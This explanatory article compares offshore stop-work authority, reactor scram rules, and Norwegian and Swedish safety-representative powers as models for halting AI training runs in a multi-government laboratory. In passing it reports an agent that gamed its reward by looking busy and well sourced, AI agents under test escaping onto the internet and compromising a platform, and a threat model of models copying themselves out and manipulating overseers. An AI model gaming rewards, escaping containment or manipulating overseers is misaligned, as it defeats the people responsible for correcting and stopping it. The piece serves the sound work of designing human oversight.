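# Stop-work authority and reactor scram as models for halting AI training runs

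## What are stop-work authority, a reactor scram and an AI training run?

Stop-work authority is the standing right of workers to stop a dangerous task without first asking a manager. Crews on US offshore oil platforms and sailors on aircraft carrier flight decks have it. Nuclear reactor operators have a similar but narrower power. They can shut down the reactor, which engineers call a scram. AI researchers have suggested similar powers for the people who train AI models, a process that can take months and develop problems overnight. This would be harder to arrange in a laboratory owned jointly by several governments, which would have to agree in advance on who may stop the work and who may restart it.

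### Reactors, platforms and flight decks

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor's chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Scram* describes the usual method as rapidly inserting control rods into the core to absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Automatic equipment can start a scram when a measurement crosses a preset value, called a setpoint, and the operator can start one by hand. A popular story traces the word to the first sustained chain reaction, in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Enrico Fermi supposedly gave Norman Hilberry the title "Safety Control Rod Axe Man" because Hilberry's job was to cut the rope holding up a backup rod. The NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth* treats the acronym as legend.

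Stop-work authority covers far more people. Under the federal regulation for US offshore oil and gas, the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, operators must give all personnel, including contractors, the authority and responsibility to stop work or decline a task, "without fear of reprisal", when they see "imminent risk or danger". Imminent danger means any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only after the one person at the facility with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger has passed or never existed and records the decision to resume in writing. If several facilities join for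 one operation, the operator must name one person with that authority over all of them.

The carrier flight deck example comes from a different literature, the study of high-reliability organisations. *Whatever your job is, we are all about doing that thing*, a study of elite air force teams, defines these as organisations that have few major accidents even though their complex surroundings would lead one to expect several. Much of the early fieldwork took place on US Navy carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged flight operations at sea to be the closest to the "edge of the envelope" of all the activities their group had studied. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has an obligation to suspend flight operations under the proper circumstances,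 without clearing it with superiors. Officers may later review or criticise the sailor's judgement, but they do not punish a mistake, and they often congratulate the sailor publicly if the call was right. Sailors have this authority because events on deck can move too fast for an appeal through the chain of command.

Researchers have since condensed such observations into general habits. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer for US hospitals, lists five: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, deference to expertise and commitment to resilience. Deference to expertise bears most directly on stopping. It means that in an emergency the person who knows most about the situation should decide, even if someone else is more senior. The habits' effect on safety is less certain than their popularity suggests. PSNet acknowledges that few studies report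 their effect on patient safety. Organisations are also labelled "high reliability" because of their accident records, so it is hard to separate the effect of their habits from that of their equipment, training or luck.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that adjusts them. A training run is one continuous stretch of that computation, lasting days to months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that often overlap.

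The first large computation is pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can resume. Engineers who halt a pretraining run therefore lose only the work done since the last checkpoint and the computing time while the chips are idle.

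Post-training then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule called the reward grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In some of these tasks the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a computer on which it can run code. During pretraining a model only processes the data that engineers feed it, but an agent takes actions while the run is still going, and its mistakes can have effects outside the training environment if its tools reach that far.

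*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early example of a training run that somebody should have stopped. The researchers were training a language model on ratings from human labellers when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what the labellers liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and the text stayed fluent. Because the labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They wrote that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers pull to stop production, could have prevented this by letting any labeller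 stop the run. The harm was trivial, but the remedy they described was stop-work authority for the labellers, who were the most junior people involved and the ones reading the output.

Other faults are much harder to see. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's training score was about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers, on questions kept out of training, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. An engineer who watched only the training score would have found no reason to intervene. The agent had learned to collect points for looking busy, well sourced and well formatted. Doubling a length limit did not stop the collapse from recurring, because the cause was how the reward added up its parts.

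Developers alternate post-training with evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, until they are satisfied with the results. They may then deploy the model to their own staff before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. In a public release, users generally either access the model through the company's servers or download the weights and run it themselves.

A halt here means stopping a training run, an evaluation or a deployed service for any length of time. Halt authority is the right to order a halt without anyone else's prior consent. The effects a halt can have differ a good deal between training, evaluation and deployment.

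| Stage | What a halt stops | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The computation | The last checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | The computation and the agents' further actions | The last checkpoint, and anything the agents have already done outside the run |
| Evaluation | The test and the agents under test | The model itself, and any effects outside the test environment |
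| Internal use | Staff access and the agents at work inside the company | The weights, and the code or research that the model has already produced |
| Public release through the developer's servers | Access for every user | The weights, in the developer's hands |
| Public release of downloadable weights | Further downloads from the developer | Every copy already made |

The last row shows a limit of halt authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so a halt has to take effect before publication. The entries for agents assume that an agent stops when its operator cuts it off. Ensuring that it does is a separate technical problem.

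### A laboratory with several governments

A joint lab is a hypothetical frontier AI laboratory that several states would own and govern together. Its founders could design it in many ways. In the simplest design, each member state has a seat on a council that meets every few months to approve budgets, large training runs and releases. A director and a technical staff do the work between meetings.

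One published design comes fairly close. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has centralized the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) in a single project under its control. She argues that AGI needs much earlier warnings than other technologies do, because catastrophic risks could arise during training or internal deployment, before any release. Someone could steal the model's weights, or a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out of the project's hardware, manipulate its overseers, or speed up AI research beyond what people can follow. She proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set factor or a model shows a listed dangerous capability.

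Quarterly reports to a council would be too slow for dangers that arise between meetings. A problem that arose at a random moment would wait about six weeks, on average, for the next meeting, and a shorter pretraining run could begin and end between two meetings. The 2019 sign error did its damage while the researchers slept. According to Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI agents under test broke out onto the open internet in July 2026 and compromised the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

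The council could hold emergency sessions, and urgent warnings can travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence dating from 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC carries warnings to a single government led by one president. The delegates to a joint lab's council would have to convene across time zones, understand a technical finding, get instructions from their capitals and then vote. Giving the director the power to halt would shorten this process considerably, though somebody would still have to reach and persuade the director. The authority to halt therefore has to exist before the danger does, and it makes sense to ask whether engineers should hold it themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends emergency pauses both from the technical staff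 upwards and from the leadership downwards.

The flight deck only partly supports that recommendation. Sailors can often see the hazard that makes them stop a landing, and the next landing is less than a minute away. An engineer on a training run may see only two curves beginning to diverge, and may be stopping a computation that several governments have paid for. Whether the same rule can work in both places depends on details that the term "stop-work authority" doesn't specify.

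### Five questions about any power to stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, offers a way to set out those details. He objects to the image of the kill switch because it turns a problem of institutions into a problem of hardware, and he breaks any power to stop into four dimensions. Put as questions, and with a fifth about restarting, they read:

1. What can be stopped? Perez's term is technical affordances: which parts of a system someone can interrupt, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm from the stop itself.
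2. Who may stop it? This is interruption authority, including the conditions on its use and the people whose objections it overrides.
3. What evidence suffices? Perez speaks of epistemic triggers, the signals that justify stepping in.
4. Whose knowledge counts? Epistemic standing settles who may start, confirm or contest a stop, and whether that takes expertise or only common sense.
5. Who may restart it, and on what conditions?

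The first four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The red button stops the steps, anyone may press it, seeing a trapped passenger is reason enough, and no training is necessary. For AI systems, nearly all of them can be in dispute. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both models from everyone. The technical means existed, but the parties disagreed about the evidence and, as Perez reads the episode, about who should make the final decision on a model's safety.

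There is some evidence for treating the means to stop a system and the authority to stop it as separate questions. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code reports of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the obstacle in informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, in that somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. In physical harms and incidents involving agents, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity. The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how language models judged what might have happened. If the pattern holds, though, a joint lab that gave its engineers authority on paper but no working means of halting its agents would leave the more common gap for agents unfilled.

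Perez's work already raises the question of restarting, under the term "reopening conditions", but the question deserves separate treatment. He surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop, and none of them fully set out when operation may resume. In practice, restarts have had to be improvised. Anthropic's models came back in stages, ending on July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the bypass that prompted the order. The offshore regulation, by contrast, gives a named individual on the facility restart authority, the right to decide that stopped work may resume. A joint lab could not simply copy that. If resuming a run required the consent of every member state, any one of them could turn an engineer's one-hour halt into a permanent ban. If the director alone decided, the director might end a halt almost immediately.

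## How is a nuclear reactor shut down, and who may order it?

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A scram, whether automatic or manual, cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in. Either kind of scram is easy to trigger, but restarting the reactor afterwards is much harder.

### From sensor to control rod

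An automatic scram takes a few seconds and has five steps.

1. Sensors measure the state of the reactor. NRC guidance on research reactors lists neutron flux (which tracks the rate of the chain reaction), fuel temperature, radiation, and the flow, temperature and level of the coolant. Power reactors also track pressure and the water level in the steam generators. Each important quantity usually has three or four separate sets of instruments, called channels.
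2. Each channel compares its reading with a setpoint and votes for a trip if the reading has passed it.
3. Logic circuits count the votes. In a common design, two of the four channels for the same quantity must agree.
4. Two circuit breakers, wired one after the other, open. Either of them is enough to cut the current to the magnets.
5. The rods drop into the core in two or three seconds and end the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off decay heat, so cooling has to continue.

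Setpoints leave a margin before the point of danger. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the federal rule on technical specifications, a plant's owner must choose these settings so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. Instruments drift, sensors lag and rods need time to fall, so the trip has to come early. Many Westinghouse plants, for example, set the high-power trip at 109% of rated power but use 118% in their accident analyses.

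Because the magnets need current to hold the rods up, a power cut or a broken wire also drops them. Many equipment failures thus stop the reactor instead of leaving it running unprotected. (Boiling water reactors, the other common type, drive their rods in from below with stored hydraulic pressure.) An AI training run would similarly stop after many equipment failures if its chips needed a fresh permission signal every few minutes to keep running.

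NRC rules also require the trip system to comply with IEEE 279, an engineering standard for protection systems. Newer plants follow its successor, IEEE 603. Both standards require a protective action such as a scram to run to completion once it starts, even if the reading that triggered it returns to normal. Returning to operation then requires a separate, deliberate action by an operator.

### Why two votes out of four

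A single channel would be simpler, but one faulty instrument could shut down the plant unnecessarily or miss a real emergency. Adding channels reduces both risks only if the voting rule requires the right number of them to agree before a shutdown.

Suppose each of four channels independently has a 1% chance of giving a false signal in some short period. The chance that none does is 0.99⁴, or 96.06%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or 3.88%. The chance of two or more false signals, which would cause a false trip, is therefore about 0.06%.

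Suppose the danger is real and each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond. The system misses the trip only if at least three of the four channels fail. The chance of exactly three failures is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99, and the chance of four is 0.01⁴, which together come to about 4 in a million. The same arithmetic gives the following results for other voting rules.

| Votes needed for a trip | False trips per million | Missed trips per million |
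|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 of 2 | 19,900 | 100 |
| 2 of 2 | 100 | 19,900 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |
| 2 of 4 | 592 | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 592 |

A two-out-of-four system has somewhat more false trips than a two-out-of-three system, but it fails to trip when it should far less often. It also makes maintenance easier, because technicians can take one channel out of service for testing and the remaining three still work as a two-out-of-three system.

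All these figures depend on the channels failing independently, but real channels share designers, suppliers, power supplies and maintenance crews. Suppose each channel still fails 1% of the time, but one in every hundred of those failures has a cause that disables all four channels at once. The shared cause alone would produce 100 missed trips per million, raising the total from 4 to about 104. Adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would barely lower that total.

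*Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, describes one way that redundant parts of a safety system can share a cause of failure. If one team tests all the parts, it may make the same mistake on each. Engineers can reduce the danger by using different teams, equipment and physical measurements.

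The same caution applies to automatic monitoring of AI. Four copies of one monitoring model would miss the same problems, so agreement among them would be little more reliable than the result from one copy. Different monitors can also fail together if they all measure the wrong quantity. In the training run that *What Broke & Why* describes, monitors tracking the training score would have detected no problem, however many there were.

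### Salem, 1983

A shared cause can defeat a protection system whose sensors and voting logic both work, as happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 25, 1983, the water level in a steam generator fell below its setpoint while operators were starting up Unit 1 and the reactor was still at low power. The channels detected the drop and the logic sent a trip signal, but neither of the two breakers opened. The operators saw that the reactor had not tripped and scrammed it by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal, and the core was not damaged.

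Both breakers had failed because a small device in each, which was supposed to release a latch when it lost voltage, had stuck. NRC investigators found that dirt, wear and lack of lubrication had probably contributed. The manual switch worked because it also energised a second device in each breaker, called a shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not reach at the time. The operators were alert, but if their switch had acted only through the devices that stuck, turning it would have had no effect.

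Investigators then discovered that the automatic trip had already failed three days earlier. On February 22 the operators had scrammed the reactor by hand at almost the same moment the automatic signal came. The rods went in, so nobody noticed that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, and the plant restarted with a protection system that did not work.

The NRC responded in July 1983 with Generic Letter 83-28, which asked all US reactor owners to review every unplanned trip properly before restarting, test equipment after maintenance and keep up with manufacturers' instructions. Plants with breakers like Salem's also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. A year later the agency adopted a rule on failed scrams, 10 CFR 50.62. Among other things, it requires pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment that stops the turbine and starts backup cooling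 water if the reactor fails to trip when it should.

### Who may scram the reactor by hand

A small, licensed group has the power to scram a reactor. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators and senior operators may manipulate the reactor's controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees. One of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A single-unit plant in operation needs at least two operators and two senior operators on each shift. A welder or chemist who sees a danger can raise the alarm, but must reach the control room to get the reactor shut down. This authority is much narrower than under the offshore rule, which lets any contractor stop a job.

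People in that group have broad authority. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2013 training text for the agency's inspectors, describes the procedures of a typical US plant. Under these procedures, operators are expected to act promptly, without asking permission, by "inserting a manual reactor trip whenever reactor safety is in jeopardy". They must also start safety systems by hand when the automatic start fails.

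An operator who can shut the reactor down alone in an emergency needs at least two other people to raise its power by a few percent. Outside an emergency, the unit supervisor has to approve every action that affects the chain reaction, a second licensed operator should check it, and a senior operator must oversee it directly.

Other standards describe the authority in similar terms:

- The American Nuclear Society's standard on plant administration, first issued as ANSI N18.7 and now called ANS-3.2, has long given operators the authority and the responsibility to shut down in two situations. One is when they judge that the reactor's safety is in jeopardy. The other is when a reading has passed a trip setpoint and the automatic shutdown has not followed.
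- An older edition of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, the agency's handbook for judging licence applications, asks plants for standing orders that set out "the reactor operator's authority and responsibilities".
- The US Department of Energy, in guidance for its own nuclear facilities (DOE (1993)), has operators take immediate safety actions in an emergency without prior approval and inform their supervisors promptly afterwards.
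- The IAEA words the duty more narrowly. Control room operators should trip the reactor if the automatic trip fails, or in other cases that the operating procedures specify.

The difference in the IAEA's wording matters because an operator who may scram whenever safety is "in jeopardy" can use their judgement in situations that the procedures don't cover. An operator limited to listed cases can defend the decision more easily afterwards, but may hesitate when a situation isn't on the list. An AI laboratory would probably have this problem often, because its list of known dangers is short and new.

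After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC made it easier for operators to act. According to the NRC, plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that crews could respond to instrument readings in a much wider range of accidents. Plants also added a shift technical advisor, an engineer trained in reactor physics who gives the crew an independent view of the plant's condition. The advisor does not need an operator's licence and does not run the controls.

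### Which of these texts are binding

Federal regulations and the plant's own licence bind a US operator directly, but NRC guidance and the industry standard ANS-3.2 do not. NRC's *Administrative Procedures* (2016), a later chapter of the agency's review plan, states that compliance with the plan is not required, although applicants must explain how any alternative meets the regulations. However, the agency asks applicants in the same chapter to commit to Regulatory Guide 1.33, which endorses ANS-3.2.

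Under the NRC licence conditions, a plant needs the agency's approval before it weakens the commitments in its quality assurance programme. The licence also typically requires written procedures on the subjects in Regulatory Guide 1.33, including who has authority over safe operation and shutdown. An operator's right to scram without asking permission therefore comes mainly from the plant's procedures, which the licence requires the owner to have and follow.

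The international texts are weaker. The IAEA writes its requirements, such as SSR-2/2 on the operation of nuclear plants, with "shall" and its more detailed guides with "should", but neither legally binds member states unless they adopt it in their own law or the agency is assisting the operation. Many states have adopted the standards, but each remains responsible for regulating its own reactors. So the IAEA is a precedent for agreeing internationally on a good shutdown rule, but a poor one for enforcing it.

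### Shutdown orders agreed in advance

Many shutdowns involve no emergency and little judgement. Every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and the limits the reactor must stay within. If the plant no longer meets one of these conditions, 10 CFR 50.36 requires the owner either to shut down the reactor or to follow a remedy that the specifications allow. The remedy is usually a repair within a fixed number of hours or days. If the owner misses the deadline, it must shut down the reactor.

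Specification 3.0.3 covers situations for which the other specifications provide no remedy. In the standard version for Westinghouse plants, the crew must begin to act within one hour, take the reactor out of operation within seven, and bring it to cold shutdown within 37 hours.

An NRC (2005) event report shows how this time limit works in practice. At 10:40 pm on September 20, 2005, a plant entered specification 3.0.3 because both trains of its residual heat removal system, which cools the core after shutdown, were inoperable. The crew began to reduce power an hour later, at 11:40 pm. By 12:04 am they had lined up cooling water to the system and restored both trains, and at 12:17 am they started back towards full power. The plant was still sending the NRC further evaluation of the equipment in November, but the crew had not needed to wait for that evaluation, or persuade a manager to accept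 the lost electricity, before reducing power.

This mechanism would suit a joint lab's council fairly well. Its members could debate the conditions for a halt before any particular run is at stake, and the staff would then apply them without calling a meeting. But it works only for conditions that somebody can write down and measure, and the reactor specifications draw on decades of engineering analysis that AI developers lack.

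Ordering a shutdown can also be a mistake. A shutdown may disturb the supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, and the plant would then need its backup cooling. If the broken equipment is part of that backup, shutting down could create the situation the plant is least able to handle. The NRC compared shutting down a plant with degraded safety equipment to keeping it running. In its data, plants lost feedwater 39 times in 66 reactor-years, or 0.58 times a year. At that rate, a plant that runs for one more day to finish a repair has about a 0.16% chance of losing feedwater that day. If shutting down is more likely than that to disturb the supply, then on this measure the plant would do better to keep running and finish the repair.

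### Breaking the licence to protect the public

Rules written in advance cannot fit every emergency, so the NRC's 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a plant in an emergency to take "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification". The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect people equally well. For example, if all the approved sources of cooling water have failed, the plant could use the only remaining source even though its licence does not allow it.

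Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The plant does not need the NRC's consent, but according to the NRC manual it must report the departure as soon as practical, and within an hour at the latest.

The phrase "as a minimum" was ambiguous. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed notice, explained that the decision passes to more senior people in the company if they are available. Those people need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to approve, which NRC staff treated as a stricter option that plants were free to choose. The staff's reading can move a technical decision away from the person who understands the reactor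 best, whereas researchers found that high-reliability organisations tend to defer to expertise. For a manual scram, by contrast, an operator does not have to hand the decision to a superior who is present.

Paragraph (dd) of the same regulation allows departures in a national security emergency when they are needed for objectives that the national command authority has designated. In a joint lab, each member government might want a similar clause for itself, and the governments' objectives could conflict.

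### Why restarting takes more approval

SSR-2/2, as the IAEA guide quotes it, requires plants to set out in writing who may restart the reactor after an unplanned shutdown, such as a scram. The operating organisation must find out what caused the event, repair and test any damaged equipment, and confirm that the safety functions still work.

After a trip, the guide has the control room operators check that the plant responded as intended and is in a safe state. A senior operations manager, or the shift's safety engineer or technical adviser, independently verifies the plant's condition with the shift supervisor's help. The plant should restart only after this verification and after the staff have identified the cause of the trip. The shift supervisor should never have the authority to restart the plant without this verification, even though the guide gives the supervisor the plant manager's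 responsibilities at night and at weekends, and lets the supervisor veto any temporary modification to the plant on personal judgement alone.

US rules require different levels of approval for a restart, depending on what went wrong. After an ordinary trip, the plant's own staff can complete the review and restart the reactor, but the NRC licence conditions require a senior operator to be on site for the recovery. At plants built to the newer seismic rules, if an earthquake is strong enough to require a shutdown, the owner must show the NRC, before resuming operation, that the equipment needed to run safely has no functional damage. If a reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, 10 CFR 50.36 forbids a restart until the NRC authorises it.

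There are good reasons to treat the decision to scram differently from the decision to restart. An operator deciding whether to scram may have seconds and incomplete information, and waiting for a second opinion could use up the time in which a scram would help. Once the rods are in, there are usually hours or days to investigate. A needless scram loses electricity and puts some strain on the equipment, but a scram that comes too late can damage the core. A successful stop can also hide the fault that made it necessary, as happened at Salem. The operators were right to scram the reactor manually on February 22, but the plant was still unsafe to restart.

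All of this assumes that stopping makes the plant safer. That is normally true of a reactor with working cooling, though at Chernobyl in 1986 a design flaw caused the rods to briefly increase the power as they were inserted. If a halt were dangerous, the case for letting one person order it alone would be weaker.

The nuclear rules specify who may restart a reactor and on what conditions, and they assign different kinds of restart to different people. A joint lab could divide the decision similarly. Technical staff who did not order the halt could approve routine restarts, and the council would decide only after a breach of a limit that the governments had set beforehand.

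## Who may stop work or hold a launch in other hazardous industries?

Only a handful of licensed people on each shift can scram a reactor. On an oil platform or an aircraft carrier's flight deck, nearly everyone can stop some operation, though often a much smaller one. The term "stop-work authority" covers three powers that people often confuse: refusing one's own task, stopping a task that others are doing nearby, and shutting down a whole facility. If a worker refuses a task, the employer can still give it to someone else, so the danger may remain. Stopping a nearby task protects everyone involved in it, but overrides colleagues who may disagree. A shutdown can halt production for days and sometimes creates new hazards.

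### US offshore platforms

The US offshore rule, 30 CFR 250.1930, lets all personnel decline their own task or stop someone else's. For example, a contractor who sees people walking under a suspended load can stop the lift even if another company employs the crane crew. The power covers only the work that creates the danger, so drilling elsewhere on the platform could continue. Significant environmental harm also counts as a danger, so a worker can stop a job that is about to pollute the sea even if nobody is likely to get hurt.

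The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore regulator, added the stop-work rule in 2013 to safety requirements that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In the Federal Register (2013), BSEE held "any and all personnel who witness" a dangerous activity responsible for stopping it. Anyone on the facility can report less urgent hazards to BSEE anonymously. One commenter noted that the regulations exempt cleaning and catering contractors from some other requirements, but BSEE kept them in the reporting scheme because they too can witness unsafe acts.

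Operators have to keep reminding people of their stop-work authority. The stop-work procedure must appear in every job safety analysis, a written breakdown of a job's steps and hazards that the supervisor prepares and everyone on the job signs. New arrivals learn the procedure during orientation, and crews review it at every safety meeting. Under the eCFR text, operators must keep records of this training and these reviews for two years. The rule does not require them to report the number of stops to BSEE, so an inspector can more easily check that a company taught workers about the authority than that anyone used it.

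The person who holds ultimate work authority under section 250.1931 has the power to restart work. Because offshore crews rotate, several companies asked BSEE to let them assign this authority to a position instead of a named person, and BSEE agreed to accept either. Everyone on the facility must know who holds the authority at all times, including when it passes to someone else. In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective.

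The weak point is that the operator chooses this person, whom the rule does not require to consult the worker who stopped the job or get a second opinion. He or she may decide that the danger never existed, order the crew back to work and write up the decision afterwards, since the rule requires the record only "as soon as practicable". That is reasonable for a crane lift, where the facts are usually plain to see, but it would be a weak safeguard for an AI training run, where few people besides the director could judge the evidence.

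### California's refineries

California's refinery safety rule, 8 CCR 5189.1, treats refusing a task and shutting down equipment as separate powers. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires refineries to have stop-work procedures that guarantee the following:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
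- Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of a process unit, because of a process safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

A process unit is one section of a refinery, such as the equipment that separates crude oil into fuels. It contains hot, pressurised and flammable material, and a badly handled shutdown can cause a release or fire. This is a good reason to leave the shutdown decision to someone who understands the whole unit. A maintenance contractor may be the first to notice a leaking pipe but may not know how closing a valve would affect equipment further along the line.

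The procedures do not have to let workers stop someone else's task, although a refinery may add that power. A contractor who sees another crew cutting into the wrong pipe can refuse to help and recommend a shutdown. Unlike the offshore rule, however, this rule does not itself give the contractor the right to order the crew to stop.

The California rule also differs from the offshore wording in that the danger need not be imminent. An operator who learns that corrosion has thinned a pipe can shut down the unit without having to argue that the pipe is about to burst. This standard would suit AI development better, because signs that a model has learned to deceive its overseers may justify a halt long before anyone can identify an imminent harm.

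Refineries must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down. The rule does not require the operator to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but if an accident follows, investigators will find a record of the warning. Workers can also report hazards anonymously, and employers must answer written reports within 30 days.

Restarting takes more work. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the employer must carry out a pre-start-up safety review before bringing hazardous material back into the process. The review confirms, among other things, that:

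- repairs follow the design specifications
- the equipment is in working order
- adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place
- the workers affected by any change have completed their training.

Workers with experience of the process must take part in the restart review, and a current operator from the unit serves as the employee representative. These workers cannot veto the restart, but they can see the evidence for it. An AI laboratory could similarly include an engineer from the halted run in its restart review.

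The rule took effect in October 2017, after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond led 15,000 people to seek medical attention. According to LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*, the state's main oil lobby sued to block the rule in 2019, and California settled in 2024. The state then proposed the amendments it had promised. As described in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), they would keep the stop-work powers unchanged but narrow the rules for worker participation. Employee representatives would have to be on site and qualified for the task, and the text would state that employers need not accept their recommendations.

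A union-backed bill, SB 966, would have moved the protections into state law. The version on the CalMatters bill tracker gave employers until April 1, 2027 to set up stop-work procedures, but the bill went to the legislature's inactive file at the end of August 2026. A month later, Gruenberg (2026) reported in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans* that the state's safety standards board had rejected the looser rules. The founders of a joint lab can expect similar pressure on any halt authority that proves expensive. They could make that authority harder to weaken by putting it in the founding treaty instead of a staff handbook.

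### US Department of Energy sites

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear weapons plants, research laboratories and contaminated sites, and contractors run most of them. Its worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851, gives the contractors' employees two rights, each with its own test.

A worker may decline an assigned task if they reasonably believe that it puts them at imminent risk of death or serious physical harm, and that there isn't enough time to deal with the danger through the normal process for reporting and correcting hazards. The worker may refuse even if these beliefs turn out to be wrong.

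The test for stopping work is broader in one respect. A worker may stop work on discovering that employees are exposed to imminently dangerous conditions "or other serious hazards". However, the worker must do so in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in the site's approved safety programme. The extra condition makes some sense, because stopping a job affects more people than declining one. But a manager could also use it afterwards to accuse a worker who correctly spotted a hazard of skipping a step.

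The rule does not specify who may restart the work. Each contractor decides that in its own procedures, so restart rules can differ between sites, although the department must approve each contractor's safety programme. This flexibility might be useful to a joint lab with computing centres in several countries, but a single training run can use chips at more than one site. If those sites had different rules, engineers might not know whether a restart at one was valid at the others.

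The department's rule also excludes radiological hazards to the extent that its nuclear safety regulations already cover them. The same site can therefore have both a general right to stop work and specialised rules for the most serious dangers.

### Norway and Sweden

In Norway and Sweden, a workers' safety representative can halt dangerous work, and the employer cannot restart it alone. This is the closest legal precedent for a halt that an AI laboratory's management could not lift by itself.

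Under section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act, a safety representative may halt work if they consider that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and that there is no other way to avert the danger. The representative may halt the work only as far as they consider necessary, and only until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it may continue. They must immediately tell the employer and explain why.

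Employees elect the representative from among themselves, normally for two years. The representative usually has an ordinary job in the same workplace and knows it well, but does not owe the position to management.

Suppose a representative at a building site thinks a scaffold is about to collapse. If the foreman agrees, the crew can fix it without a formal halt. If the foreman insists the scaffold is safe, the representative can halt work on it while work continues on the rest of the site. The foreman can then repair the scaffold or call the inspectorate and argue the case, but cannot order the crew back onto it in the meantime.

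Sweden's Work Environment Act gives safety representatives a similar power in chapter 6, section 7. When work poses an immediate and serious danger, the representative must first ask the employer to fix it. If the employer does not do so immediately, the representative can stop the work until the Swedish Work Environment Authority decides the matter. The representative can lift the stop once the employer has removed the danger, so the authority has to decide only when the two sides disagree. The representative can also stop work that someone is doing alone if safety requires it and the employer does not act.

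In Sweden, a local trade union that has a collective agreement with the employer usually appoints the representative. If there is no such union, the employees choose. For small workplaces, unions can also appoint regional representatives, who may come from outside the company. An outside representative could be useful in a laboratory where everybody depends on the same director for promotion.

A Norwegian representative is not liable for losses that the business suffers because of a halt under section 6-3, and the Swedish act contains a similar exemption. Without this protection, an employer could sue a representative over a lost day's production, and few people would risk their savings on a judgement made in minutes. The protection applies even if the inspectorate later disagrees with the representative.

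The Norwegian text is somewhat more protective because it requires only that the representative "considers" the danger to exist. The Swedish wording seems to require that the danger actually exist, which leaves more room for argument after a false alarm. The Norwegian wording would be the better starting point for AI, because engineers will often disagree about what a warning sign means.

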